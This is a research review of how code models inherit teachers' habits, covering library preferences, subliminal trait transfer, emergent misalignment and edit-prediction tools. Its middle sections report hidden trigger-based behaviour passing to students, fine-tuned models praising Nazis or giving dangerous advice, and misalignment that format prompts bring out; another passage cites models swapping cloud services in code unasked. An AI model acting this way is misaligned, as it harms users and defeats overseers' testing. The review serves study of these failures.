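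The study did not train any students, so what follows is inference. A teacher trained before a library changed will tend to write the old call, and a newer student may learn that call as current practice. Tests won't catch this if they run with an old version of the library. Synthetic edits may be especially vulnerable, because a teacher editing an old project is given the kind of code that prompted outdated calls in this experiment.

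### Favorite libraries and other habits

Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, gave eight models 525 Python tasks and told them to use an external library, without naming one. The models used NumPy, a library for numerical work, in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions don't use it. Their library preferences were similar when the prompt was worded differently.

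Each model used only 32 to 39 libraries across all the tasks. That number alone is weak evidence of the lack of diversity that Twist and colleagues see in it, because the reference solutions used only 34. The models' choice of programming language is clearer evidence. The researchers described five projects that need high performance or close control of memory, for which Python is a poor choice, and collected 100 responses per project from each model. Python was still the most common choice, at 58%, and no model chose Rust.

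*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) found that AI-written C++ used about twice as many local loops as human code and 30% to 40% fewer library calls. A model's preferences can also affect its edits. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) cites a study in which models replaced the cloud services in existing code without being asked. If a developer trained a student model on such an edit, the student would learn the replacement along with the requested change.

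Direct evidence shows that students learn habits from their teachers. Models trained on rewritten code also changed function names to fit Python's conventions, and one editing product's student learned to undo what the user had just typed. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) found that students answering new prompts reproduced their own teacher's characteristic sentence patterns more than those of other possible teachers.

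*Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared SWE-smith's 32-billion-parameter student with its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The student had learned all of the teacher's types of action but used them less evenly, with an entropy 0.41 bits lower. This suggests narrowing in a single step of distillation, though the evidence comes from one pair of models.

Training on model output may strengthen a model's preference for particular libraries or languages, but this is still an inference. Twist and colleagues warn of a "vicious cycle" but did not train any models to test it. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) found that models succeed more often with mainstream languages and frameworks, and inferred from this a long-term loss of variety.

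Correctness filters could contribute to such a loss by rejecting more programs in languages the teacher writes less well. Developers can prevent this by setting the share of each language in the training data, as NextCoder's developers did, but setting the share of every library and coding habit is harder.

Public code shows that an arbitrary habit can spread, but not how it spreads. On Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, programmers often choose 42 as the random seed, the number that makes a random process repeatable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) reports that the share choosing 42 rose sharply after AI coding assistants appeared and reached 91.9% in May 2026. The code also became more similar in wording, but not in its approach to the problems. These changes could have come from people accepting the same suggestions, even if no model had learned from another's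 output.

### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data that has nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. A typical experiment works like this:

1. Researchers tell a model that it loves owls. This is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers, and a filter removes anything except correctly formatted numbers.
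3. A fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction about owls, trains on these lists.
4. The researchers ask this student for its favorite animal. They compare it with a control student, which trained on numbers from the same model without the instruction.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 lists per trait and confirmed the effect. They also tried other traits. In the most striking case, a Qwen2.5-7B student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. The effect was uneven, though. Qwen students whose teachers loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did, and Ministral-8B showed almost no effect for any trait.

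Inspecting the data may not reveal a hidden trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the teacher's numbers from the control's, and it did barely better than chance. Cloud and colleagues found that traits also pass through code and written reasoning, and Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) confirmed this for code in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*.

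### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect by the weights that teacher and student have in common. A simplified version of the argument starts with a model with weights θ₀ and a teacher with weights θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is a small change that gives it the trait. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the original model's by about JΔ. If a student starts at θ₀ and trains to reduce the squared difference, its first update is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this update and the teacher's own change is

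Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the update never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input. Training on numbers can therefore move the student towards a teacher with a preference for owls. A student that starts from different weights has a different J, so the expression is no longer a square and the guarantee no longer holds.

The argument covers only small changes and a student that sees the teacher's full outputs instead of samples. It also doesn't directly apply to a teacher that has the same weights as the student and differs only in its instructions. Blank and colleagues offer an explanation for that case. They measured the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, and averaged the change that the instruction caused:

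v = average of h(instruction + x) − h(neutral instruction + x)

where h gives the activations and x is a prompt. Training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait passed on. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the trait.

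This also helps explain why some traits don't transfer. Adding the direction for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs to the original model did not make it prefer those animals, and students didn't learn those preferences either.

### Transfer between different base models

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that such transfer occurs but is usually much weaker. They tried many training settings on small open models, mostly versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters. The table shows how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control did, and the median gain in those successful runs.

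| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A student trained on programs from an unrelated model family should therefore pick up little in this way. The risk is greater when a developer gives one copy of a model special instructions or extra training, then uses its output to train another copy.

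Researchers also disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, and that it depended on the prompt. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt (standing instructions) as training, but in 12.9% with no system prompt. The original model mentioned them in 8.9%.

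Tang and colleagues got transfer when they trained all of Pythia's weights, so LoRA isn't necessary. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) suggests that LoRA helps transfer by keeping the student close to the original model.

Rewriting the data does not reliably stop traits from passing to the student. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal. But Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with ones drawn independently at random, matching only how often the teacher used each number. This kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

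*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) gave a teacher a hidden habit of refusing requests that contained a trigger. The habit passed weakly or not at all to students trained on the teacher's sampled text, but it could pass strongly to students trained on its full token probabilities. Most of the code experiments in this report use sampled text, which gives a student less information about such behavior.

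In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), each student taught the next. If a trait reached the first student, it weakened only slowly over later generations.

### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, the training data usually has a visible flaw, unlike the harmless-looking data in subliminal learning, but the student's behavior changes far beyond that flaw. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. The resulting model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice when asked questions unrelated to code.

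*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that the original researchers had picked for their interesting results, compared with 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Betley and colleagues used two control datasets. One answered the same requests with secure code. The other paired the insecure answers with requests for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests. The second result suggests that insecure code alone isn't enough to cause it, and that the model also learns from what the answer implies about the assistant's intentions.

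Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) later tested harmless controls more widely in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained on the same prompts with harmless answers, which caused almost no misalignment. However, they cite other studies that produced the effect with examples that were each innocuous, such as facts that implied a particular persona. In their own experiments, models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways, so a single score misses much of the effect.

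The cause is still disputed. Domingues and colleagues describe three kinds of explanation: the data strengthens a harmful persona already in the model, the data implies bad intentions, or the effect comes from the training process itself. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites evidence that a general tendency to misbehave is a more stable solution for the model than learning to misbehave only in code.

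Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest that the amount of training matters. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently (in both of two runs) in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Misalignment usually appeared after a model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven open-model runs that showed the effect, stopping training earlier avoided measurable misalignment while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about writing insecure code.

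Stopping training early is an easy remedy, but a model that passes the usual tests may still be misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein found that one of their early-stopped models behaved much like the fully trained version when given adversarial prompts.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with other remedies. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But when the researchers told it to format its answers as Python strings, the rate rose to 25.0%. With only 20% insecure code, the rate under that instruction was still 22.3%.

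Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code worked better. It reduced the misalignment rate with the Python format to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without that format. Inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training to make the bad behavior seem expected, also left misalignment that particular prompts could bring out.

Even the educational control was less safe than it had seemed. GPT-4.1 trained on that dataset gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when Dubiński and colleagues put the questions in a classroom setting like the one in the training data, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. The rate for GPT-4o was 0.3%, and GPT-4.1 trained on secure code stayed near zero. Agents that learn to insert bugs through self-play also write them on request, as in the educational data, so testing these agents only with ordinary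 questions could miss this kind of misalignment.

These datasets are much more extreme than a teacher's accidental mistakes, because every coding answer in the insecure set is flawed. With the Python format, Dubiński and colleagues found some misalignment even when insecure code made up just 5% of the training mixture. In Improta and colleagues' public code, about 1% of functions had security flaws that Semgrep could detect, but their experiment measured only the quality of the resulting code.

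## Reports from deployed edit-prediction tools

Companies that make code editors have found inherited habits in their products. An editor with next-edit prediction requests a suggestion from its model at almost every keystroke, and the programmer accepts one by pressing Tab, so a habit too minor to affect a benchmark can make the editor unpleasant to use. Nearly all the published evidence comes from these companies, which have good reason to present their products well, but several describe their failures in useful detail.

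### Zed's training data

Zed released its first model, now known as Zeta1, in February 2025. The developers first tried prompting a general Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, but changes to the prompt that fixed one test case tended to break another. They decided to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model instead, but they had no training examples, so they had Claude write about 50 (Zed, 2025). They trained the model on these, then built up a set of about 400 examples by using it within the company.

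Zeta1 still made random insertions and deletions, and more examples of good edits didn't help. Direct preference optimization on about 150 further examples, which contrasted good edits with bad ones, did help. Zed's *We Rebuilt Zeta from the Training Data Up*, from March 2026, puts Zeta1's hand-picked training set at around 500 examples.

Zed's developers wanted far more data for Zeta2 and turned first to commits. Commits leave out the intermediate steps, so the developers had a model reconstruct edits that might have led to each one. They found the reconstructed edits "too clean" because they lacked the typos, second thoughts and corrections of real work. The developers kept these examples for testing but stopped training on them.

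They instead collected real editing states from users who had agreed to share data, and only in open-source projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the teacher model, generated the next edit for about 100,000 of these states.

Zeta2's acceptance rate is 30% higher than Zeta1's, but Zed publishes neither rate, and the training data was not the only change. Zeta2 also receives a more detailed edit history and definitions from other files, responds faster, and uses a different base model, ByteDance's Seed-Coder-8B. When the developers trained Seed-Coder and the older Qwen model on the same data, Seed-Coder's acceptance rate was only about 1% higher, so the new base model probably explains little of the gain. Zed made the other changes together, so their effects can't be separated.

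### The reversal problem

While developing Zeta2, Zed found that the model sometimes tried to delete what the user had just typed. Suppose a programmer is adding tax to an invoice and has typed only the name of a new variable (an invented example):

```python
def invoice(items):
    subtotal = sum(item.price for item in items)
    tax
    return subtotal
```

A useful suggestion would finish the line:

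```diff
-    tax
+    tax = subtotal * 0.2
```

A reversal removes it:

```diff
-    tax
```

According to Zed, the student learned this habit from its teacher, Sonnet. Sonnet tended to tidy up the whole region instead of continuing the user's work, and it removed unfinished typing as if it were a mistake.

The reversal repairs the code. The unfinished function fails when it runs because `tax` has no value, and it works without that line. A filter that ran tests would therefore accept the reversal, which is a bad suggestion only because the user had just typed the word on purpose.

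The developers made several changes:

1. They rewrote the teacher's prompt so that it would treat the user's latest typing as intentional.
2. They divided the edit history more finely. A single summary of the last ten minutes doesn't show which characters came last.
3. They added automatic checks on the teacher's answers. Kunkle (2026), in *How We Built Zeta2*, a talk by the head of Zed's edit-prediction work, explains that simple rules look for reversals and for changes outside the permitted region. An answer that fails goes to another frontier model, along with a description of the fault, for repair.
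4. They began to track the reversal ratio, the share of predictions that undo what the user just typed.

Zed hasn't published the ratio before and after these changes, so we don't know how well they worked.

The separate measure is necessary because Zed's main offline test compares the student's edits with the teacher's, so a student that copied the teacher's reversals would score well. The test's score, deltaChrF, compares short runs of characters in the two edits. When the developers read the cases with the largest differences, they found that most of the student's suggestions were reasonable but took a different direction from the teacher's.

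The test uses three teacher answers per example so that it penalizes legitimate variety less than it would with one. For the invoice, one answer might calculate the tax directly, another might call a function, and a third might also change the `return` line. But all three come from the same teacher, so they can still share its tendencies.

### Using what the programmer finally wrote

Zed has also experimented with using the code that the user eventually writes. The editor waits until the region has not changed for ten seconds, then saves the code there, which Kunkle calls the region's settled state. Settled code is a noisy training target. The programmer may have changed plans, or a coding agent may have rewritten the region, so a prediction that was sensible at the time can look wrong.

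To find the predictable cases, the developers can generate several predictions from the original state and measure how far each is from the settled code. One measure is the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. Ten teacher predictions for each of 100,000 examples would take a million requests to an expensive model. The student costs far less to run, so Kunkle describes sampling it about 50 times per example instead. The distances sort the examples into three groups:

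- If every prediction is far from the settled code, the user probably changed direction, and the example is noise.
- If the predictions are very close, the edit was obvious and the model has little to learn from it.
- If they are almost right, the example may contain something the model doesn't yet know.

The training target is usually the prediction closest to the settled code, not the settled code itself. This is a form of self-training, filtered by the user's later code. That filter is more independent than the model's own judgment but not fully external, because the settled code may include a suggestion the user accepted from Zeta2.

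Kunkle expects the almost-right cases to teach the model about functions newer than its training data, but even the closest of the 50 predictions may leave out the new function. He gave no results for the method.

### GitHub's pull requests and recorded sessions

Human-written data can also fail, as GitHub found with its Copilot assistant, which has offered next edit suggestions since February 2025. In November 2025, GitHub reported that its first attempt at a custom model used pull requests from inside the company. The model tended not to edit unfinished code or the line the user was typing, and it often suggested nothing. In practice it did worse than a general model without that training.

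GitHub gives several reasons. Like commits, pull requests show only finished code, without the steps that led to it or any abandoned work. They also contain almost no cases in which the right response is to do nothing, but that can't explain why the model did nothing too often. The lack of unfinished code is a more convincing explanation, though GitHub didn't test the reasons separately.

The developers then recorded editing sessions from volunteers inside the company. A model fine-tuned on these sessions was the first to beat the general models, and a small set of high-quality edits worked better than a larger, less carefully selected set. People had written the code in both the pull requests and the recordings, so synthetic data did not cause the earlier model's failure.

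GitHub later added reinforcement learning in which a large reasoning model graded the suggestions. This let the developers also train on editing states with no recorded next edit. For the November 2025 release, they used models to filter out ambiguous examples and trained on data distilled from larger models. GitHub doesn't say how much of the training data was distilled or how much the distilled data helped.

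The table compares each 2025 release with the version it was tested against. The last two columns can be calculated from the others if GitHub measures acceptances and hides as shares of the suggestions shown.

| Release | Shown rate | Acceptance rate | Hide rate | Total accepted | Total hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% | −3% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% | −35% |
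| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% | −44% |

The May and November models had higher acceptance rates but made fewer suggestions. Programmers seem to have accepted about as many suggestions in total as before, or slightly fewer, and hidden far fewer. That helps someone trying to concentrate, but it could come entirely from withholding poor suggestions, without any improvement in the good ones. Zeta2's 30% gain could have the same explanation, since Zed doesn't report how many suggestions each model displayed.

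Recorded sessions can also skew a model's predictions. *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026) describes a Copilot model that predicts where in a file the next edit belongs. The developers replayed recorded sessions and turned every cursor movement into a training example. The data contained far fewer examples of staying put than of jumping, so the model suggested jumps too often. They then added examples in which the user was partway through typing a name and a jump would make no sense.

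In a randomized test with users, adding this model increased the amount of code written through next-edit suggestions by 23%, but users rejected distant suggestions more often than nearby ones. The developers then used reinforcement learning to reward predictions close to where the user's cursor went next, which increased the amount of code written through suggestions and reduced rejections.

### What acceptance rates leave out

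A user can accept a suggestion that contains a bug, or accept it and delete it a minute later. GitHub's *The road to better completions* (October 2025) warns that focusing on acceptance can favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts the characters that users accept and keep. Rewarding length is risky too, because an early version of the model learned to write longer completions by adding unnecessary comments.

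The way an editor displays suggestions can matter more than the model. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (November 2026), a Microsoft paper, describes a single model that replaced three. In the final comparison, the new model and its display settings reduced dismissed suggestions per user by 10.06%, but the result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In another experiment, the developers kept the model fixed and reduced dismissals by 22.40% by stopping ignored suggestions from reappearing.

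The same project's developers noticed a fault while using the tool themselves that their offline benchmarks and online measures had not captured. When a programmer added a `password` field after `email`, the model might write the correct code for the new field but put it before `email`, then repeat the mistake in later edits. The developers then had a model rewrite the faulty training examples and created a small set of test cases for this kind of failure.

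Zed's next release, Zeta2.1 in May 2026, improved the product with little change in acceptance. It rewrites only the code near its intended change instead of a large region around the cursor. Zed reports that this cut the average output from about 270 tokens to 90 and the median response time from 189 to 136 milliseconds. The acceptance rate rose by only 0.51%, while explicit rejections fell by 4.10%.

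Zed is also testing measures of what happens after a prediction is accepted. One is how many of the predicted characters remain in the settled code, and another is whether the editor reports more or fewer errors. Both are better indicators of correctness than acceptance is, though code can survive, produce no error messages and still be wrong.

None of these companies reports how varied its model's suggestions are. A model that offers everyone the same common solution can still have a high acceptance rate. Editors usually show one suggestion at a time, so users can't see how narrow the range is.

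### Instinct, Sweep and NES

Three other developers describe their data in enough detail to compare with Zed's and GitHub's. In *Introducing Instinct*, Iyer and Sesti (2025) explain how Continue, which makes a coding assistant, collected more than 4,000 edits from its own staff. Its model learned to predict what the programmer did next rather than what a teacher model would have done. The developers grouped individual keystrokes into complete edits and removed cases in which someone went back and forth over the same lines, so the data was tidier than actual typing.

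Continue's staff write mostly TypeScript, so the developers used a Qwen model to translate the edits into Java, C, Python and Rust, which produced more than 4,000 synthetic examples. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with SeleKT, the method from the NextCoder project that limits how many weights change.

Claude judged how well the models' suggestions matched the programmers' edits, on a scale from 0 to 5. Instinct averaged 3.877 and Zeta1 3.735. Iyer and Sesti don't give the number of test cases or the margin of error, so it is unclear whether such a small difference means anything.

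*Open sourcing a 1.5B parameter Next-Edit Autocomplete Model* describes how Sweep, a maker of coding tools, trained its models on about 100,000 examples from popular GitHub repositories. The first version sometimes wrote code with broken syntax and made changes that were too large. Sweep attributes the oversized changes to training on finished files, which are wordier than code in progress. Sweep then used reinforcement learning to reward valid syntax and changes of a suitable size.

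Sweep counts a suggestion as correct only if it exactly matches the expected edit, apart from spacing. The published overall scores were 67.82% for its 1.5-billion-parameter model, 43.27% for Zeta1 and 25.30% for Instinct. Sweep describes the overall score as the average of five tests, but the published results of those tests average 69.2% for its own model, 64.5% for Zeta1 and 22.9% for Instinct. By that calculation, Sweep's lead over Zeta1 is about 5 points rather than 25.

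Instinct comes well behind Zeta1 either way, which contradicts Continue's result. Sweep blames the format of Instinct's training examples, which used markers that the base model had not learned, and reports that Instinct repeated itself endlessly in about 10% of cases. The gap is therefore weak evidence about whether Continue's recorded edits were good training data.

The two companies also disagree about what counts as a correct suggestion. Continue's judge gives a score of 3 to an edit that differs from the programmer's but an expert might reasonably make. Sweep argues that most next edits are highly predictable, such as repeats of the last change elsewhere, and that an almost correct suggestion can be worse than none. Zed found many cases with several good answers. Some edits can be predictable while others have several good answers, so the ranking of two models may depend on the mix of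 edits in the test.

*NES* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that more than 20,000 developers use at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. One model predicts the location of the next edit and another writes it. The training data came from recorded editing sessions, with about 200,000 examples for the writing model. A language model checked whether each edit followed logically from the earlier ones. If it did, the programmer's edit became the training target; otherwise, the target was to leave the code unchanged.

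The table shows results for the model that writes edits, averaged over four languages. The second column is the share of necessary edits that a model reproduced exactly, and the third is the share of cases where it correctly changed nothing.

| Model | Exact edits | Correctly unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, untrained | 8.1% | 8.3% |
| Zeta1 | 12.6% | 40.7% |
| Claude 4 | 23.1% | 14.7% |
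| NES | 27.7% | 86.3% |

The researchers built the test the same way as their training data, which gives NES an advantage. Claude 4's results are still relevant to Zed's experience with its teacher. Claude 4 reproduced edits better than Zeta1 did, but it changed the code in most cases where it should have left it alone. A capable general model can be a poor teacher for this task if developers don't correct its tendency to make unnecessary edits.

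Training a model to leave code alone can make it worse at editing. When Chen, Xiao and colleagues raised the share of unchanged examples in the training data from 10% to 60%, the rate at which the model correctly left code alone rose from 89.1% to 96.5%, but its rate of exact edits fell from 22.1% to 17.3%. They chose a share of 20%.

The researchers multiplied the true acceptance rates by 1.84, the average number of lines per accepted suggestion, to get their reported rates of 43.44% for edits and 51.55% for locations. Without this adjustment, the rates are about 23.6% and 28.0%. The adjusted rates can exceed 100%, so they are not comparable with another tool's acceptance rate.

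Zed could in principle provide a fairer comparison because, as *Choose Your Edit Prediction Provider* (2026) announced, its users can switch between Zeta, Sweep, Copilot's suggestions and other models in the same editor. But users who choose a model may differ from those who keep the default, so a fair test would have to assign models at random.

### Real starting states and real answers

A training example for next-edit prediction pairs the state of the code with the edit that should follow. Toolmakers differ in which of the two they take from developers' actual work.

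| Model | Starting state | Next edit |
|---|---|---|
| Zeta2 | Recorded in the editor | Written by a teacher model |
| GitHub's first attempt | Taken from pull requests | Taken from pull requests |
| GitHub's released models | Recorded in the editor | Written by people, later partly by models |
| Instinct | Recorded, with some machine translations | Written by people, with some machine translations |
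| Sweep | Taken from public repositories | Taken from public repositories |
| NES | Recorded in the editor | Written by people, or no change |

The case for real starting states is fairly consistent. Zed and GitHub both began with finished code, found that it didn't prepare a model for code in progress, and switched to recordings. However, neither published a controlled comparison, and Sweep reports good results without recordings. Lu and colleagues call commits an "ideal foundation" for this task, but their test cases also came from commits, so they couldn't measure how the model would handle a half-typed word.

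The evidence on answers is much weaker. A programmer's actual next edit shows what someone wanted, but it may have been impossible to predict. A teacher's answer depends only on information that the student also receives, but it can carry the teacher's habits, even when the starting states are real. Reversals arise only when the user has just typed something, so examples made from finished code would have been less likely to reveal them.

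No developer has published the experiment that would settle the question. Developers would train two student models on the same recorded states, one on the teacher's answers and the other on the users' own edits, with unpredictable edits removed. They could then compare the students' errors, the variety of their suggestions and their acceptance rates.

The distinction between real states and synthetic answers also becomes less clear when a model predicts several edits in a row. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes how the developers made examples with up to ten edits. They applied a recorded edit to the code, had their strongest model predict the next one, and repeated the process. Only the first starting state was entirely real, because every later one included a model's predicted edits. The developers filtered the examples using automatic format checks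 and a model's judgment of quality.

Recorded states increasingly contain model output. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* reports that, from April 24, 2026, GitHub would train on data from individual Copilot users who didn't opt out, including the assistant's outputs. When a user accepts a suggestion, it becomes part of the code from which the next prediction starts, so a state recorded for a new model may already contain edits that an earlier version suggested.

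## Surveys of machine-written code in public repositories

Researchers estimate the share of machine-written code in public repositories either by training a classifier to recognize it or by counting the signatures that some coding tools leave in their output.

### Recognizing machine-written functions

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, used a classifier to detect AI-written code on GitHub from 2019 to 2024. They estimate that by December 2024 AI wrote 30.1% of new or heavily changed Python functions from US contributors. Among the five other countries they studied, Germany had the highest share at 24.3% and China the lowest at 11.7%.

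To get examples of known authorship for a classifier, the researchers took about 4,000 human-written functions, mostly from 2018, before capable code models existed. One model described each function in English, and another wrote a new function from the description. The researchers then trained a network to tell the human-written functions from the model-written ones by their words, comments and the way values pass between variables.

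On examples kept out of training, the classifier had an AUC of 0.964, which means it gives a randomly chosen machine-written function a higher AI score than a randomly chosen human one about 96% of the time. It may be less accurate on real repositories, because the test examples were complete functions written from a description, while programmers also use AI to finish functions they have started and edit what it writes.

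### How false positives distort the share

Even a good classifier flags some human code. Suppose it flags 90% of machine-written functions and 10% of human ones, consistent with an AUC of about 0.96. If 5% of all functions are machine-written, it flags 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 14% of them. That is almost three times the true share, and about two thirds of the flagged functions are human.

Daniotti and colleagues correct for this. If d is the share flagged, the estimated true share is

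(d − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

In the example, (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) gives the correct 5%. But the correction works only if the error rates still hold for the code under study. The last column below shows the result if the false-positive rate has risen to 15% and the researcher still uses 10%.

| True share | Share flagged at 10% false positives | Corrected estimate | Corrected estimate if the rate is really 15% |
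|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0% | 6% |
| 5% | 14% | 5% | 11% |
| 30% | 34% | 30% | 34% |

The false-positive rate could well rise, since human style changes and programmers may pick up habits from AI tools. Daniotti and colleagues added some later human code to their examples, but it came from HumanEval and a multilingual version of it, which cover only 164 problems. The estimate can also be too low. If the classifier recognizes only 70% of the code that newer models write, a true share of 30% produces an estimate of 22.5%.

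These errors matter most when the true share is small. The estimated US share was about zero in 2020 and jumped soon after the releases of GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4. A gradual change in human style wouldn't produce jumps at those dates, so the growth is probably real even if the 30.1% estimate is off by several percentage points.

Formatters make detection harder because they rewrite spacing, line breaks and quotation marks to a fixed standard, which removes some of the differences between authors. Small edits are even harder to classify because a one-line change contains little evidence of who or what wrote it. Daniotti and colleagues left out any function in which a commit changed 80% of the lines or less, so their estimate largely excludes the kind of edits that next-edit prediction produces.

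### Counting signatures

Zi and colleagues built AgentPack using signatures such as an agent's name as co-author of a commit. Such signatures are good evidence that an agent took part, but signing is voluntary, so counting them gives only a minimum for how often agents took part.

Survey results depend heavily on which signatures researchers look for and in which repositories. Stephen O'Grady of RedMonk, an analyst firm, looked for two kinds of signature in fifteen large projects and found them on under 1% of commits in the first half of 2026. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) looked for four kinds in 5,682 repositories behind widely used software packages and found them on 4.13% of commits over the same months. The monthly rate in those repositories rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026.

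Surveys of pull requests report higher figures. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) reports that agents co-authored 2% of pull requests in a million repositories in October 2025 and 10% in May 2026. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) found agent marks on 30.1% of public pull requests across 32 programming languages in October 2026. The share ranged from 16.3% for Vue to 42.6% for Swift.

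| Source | What it counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniotti and colleagues | Python functions by US contributors, using a classifier | December 2024 | 30.1% |
| RedMonk | Signed commits in 15 large projects | First half of 2026 | Under 1% |
| *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* | Signed commits in 5,682 repositories | July 2026 | 5.32% |
| AI World | Signed pull requests in 1 million repositories | May 2026 | 10% |
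| Amplifying | Marked pull requests in 32 languages | October 2026 | 30.1% |
| Amplifying | Marked pull requests among the latest 1,990 | Late November 2026 | 17.8% |

The two 30.1% figures match only by coincidence. One is a share of functions and the other is a share of pull requests, which can contain any mix of human- and machine-written lines.

Amplifying's own figures vary widely. Besides the 30.1% and 17.8%, its *Agent Trends* gives 32.5% for a sample that ran to late September. Sampling error for a share based on 1,990 pull requests is typically about one percentage point, too small to explain the difference. The samples may cover different kinds of repositories or different times of day. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* also warns that some of its large counts can vary by 30% to 40% between runs.

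Many signatures are never added or are later lost. Some tools, including OpenAI's Codex when it runs on the programmer's computer, save work under the programmer's own name. A squash merge, which combines the commits of a pull request into one, removes Claude Code's marks. Cursor signed almost nothing before February 2026, so part of the measured growth since then comes from better labelling. Detection can also fail. Amplifying's weekly count for Google's agent Jules fell from about 27,000 pull requests in late October to 9 in late November, which looks more like a measurement fault than a real decline.

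Based on these figures, models appear to write a substantial and growing share of new public code, perhaps a third or more in some languages, but less in the established projects that other software depends on. Nobody has a precise figure for late 2026. A collection of public code also includes older code, so its machine-written share is lower than that of new code alone.

Human review filters some of this code before it reaches a training set. Amplifying examined 268 merged agent pull requests from July and August 2026, all from repositories that belonged to organizations or had at least ten stars (users' bookmarks). A person other than the author had reviewed 44% of them. The pull requests' authors may have checked the rest themselves, but there is no public record of it.

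### Duplication and refactoring

GitClear, a company that sells software for measuring programmers' work, publishes the most widely quoted figures on how code has changed. Its 2026 study with GitKraken covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026, and about a quarter of the commits were AI-assisted. According to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), the study found these changes:

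- Duplication, meaning five or more meaningful lines in a row that repeat, rose by 81%.
- Moved code, which GitClear treats as a sign that programmers are reorganizing and reusing what they have, fell by 70%.
- Changes to code more than a year old fell by 74%.
- Code that hides errors became 47% more common.

The last of these could matter for training. Here is an invented example:

```python
def load_price(path):
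    try:
        return float(open(path).read())
    except Exception:
        return 0.0
```

If the file is missing, the function returns a price of zero instead of an error. It passes any test that supplies a valid file, so a filter that runs such tests would keep it, and a student model could learn the same pattern.

An earlier report, GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025), analyzed 211 million changed lines of code from 2020 to 2024, some of them from repositories owned by large companies. It found that copied code had exceeded moved code for the first time. GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics* puts the share of moved code at 25% in 2021 and under 10% by 2024.

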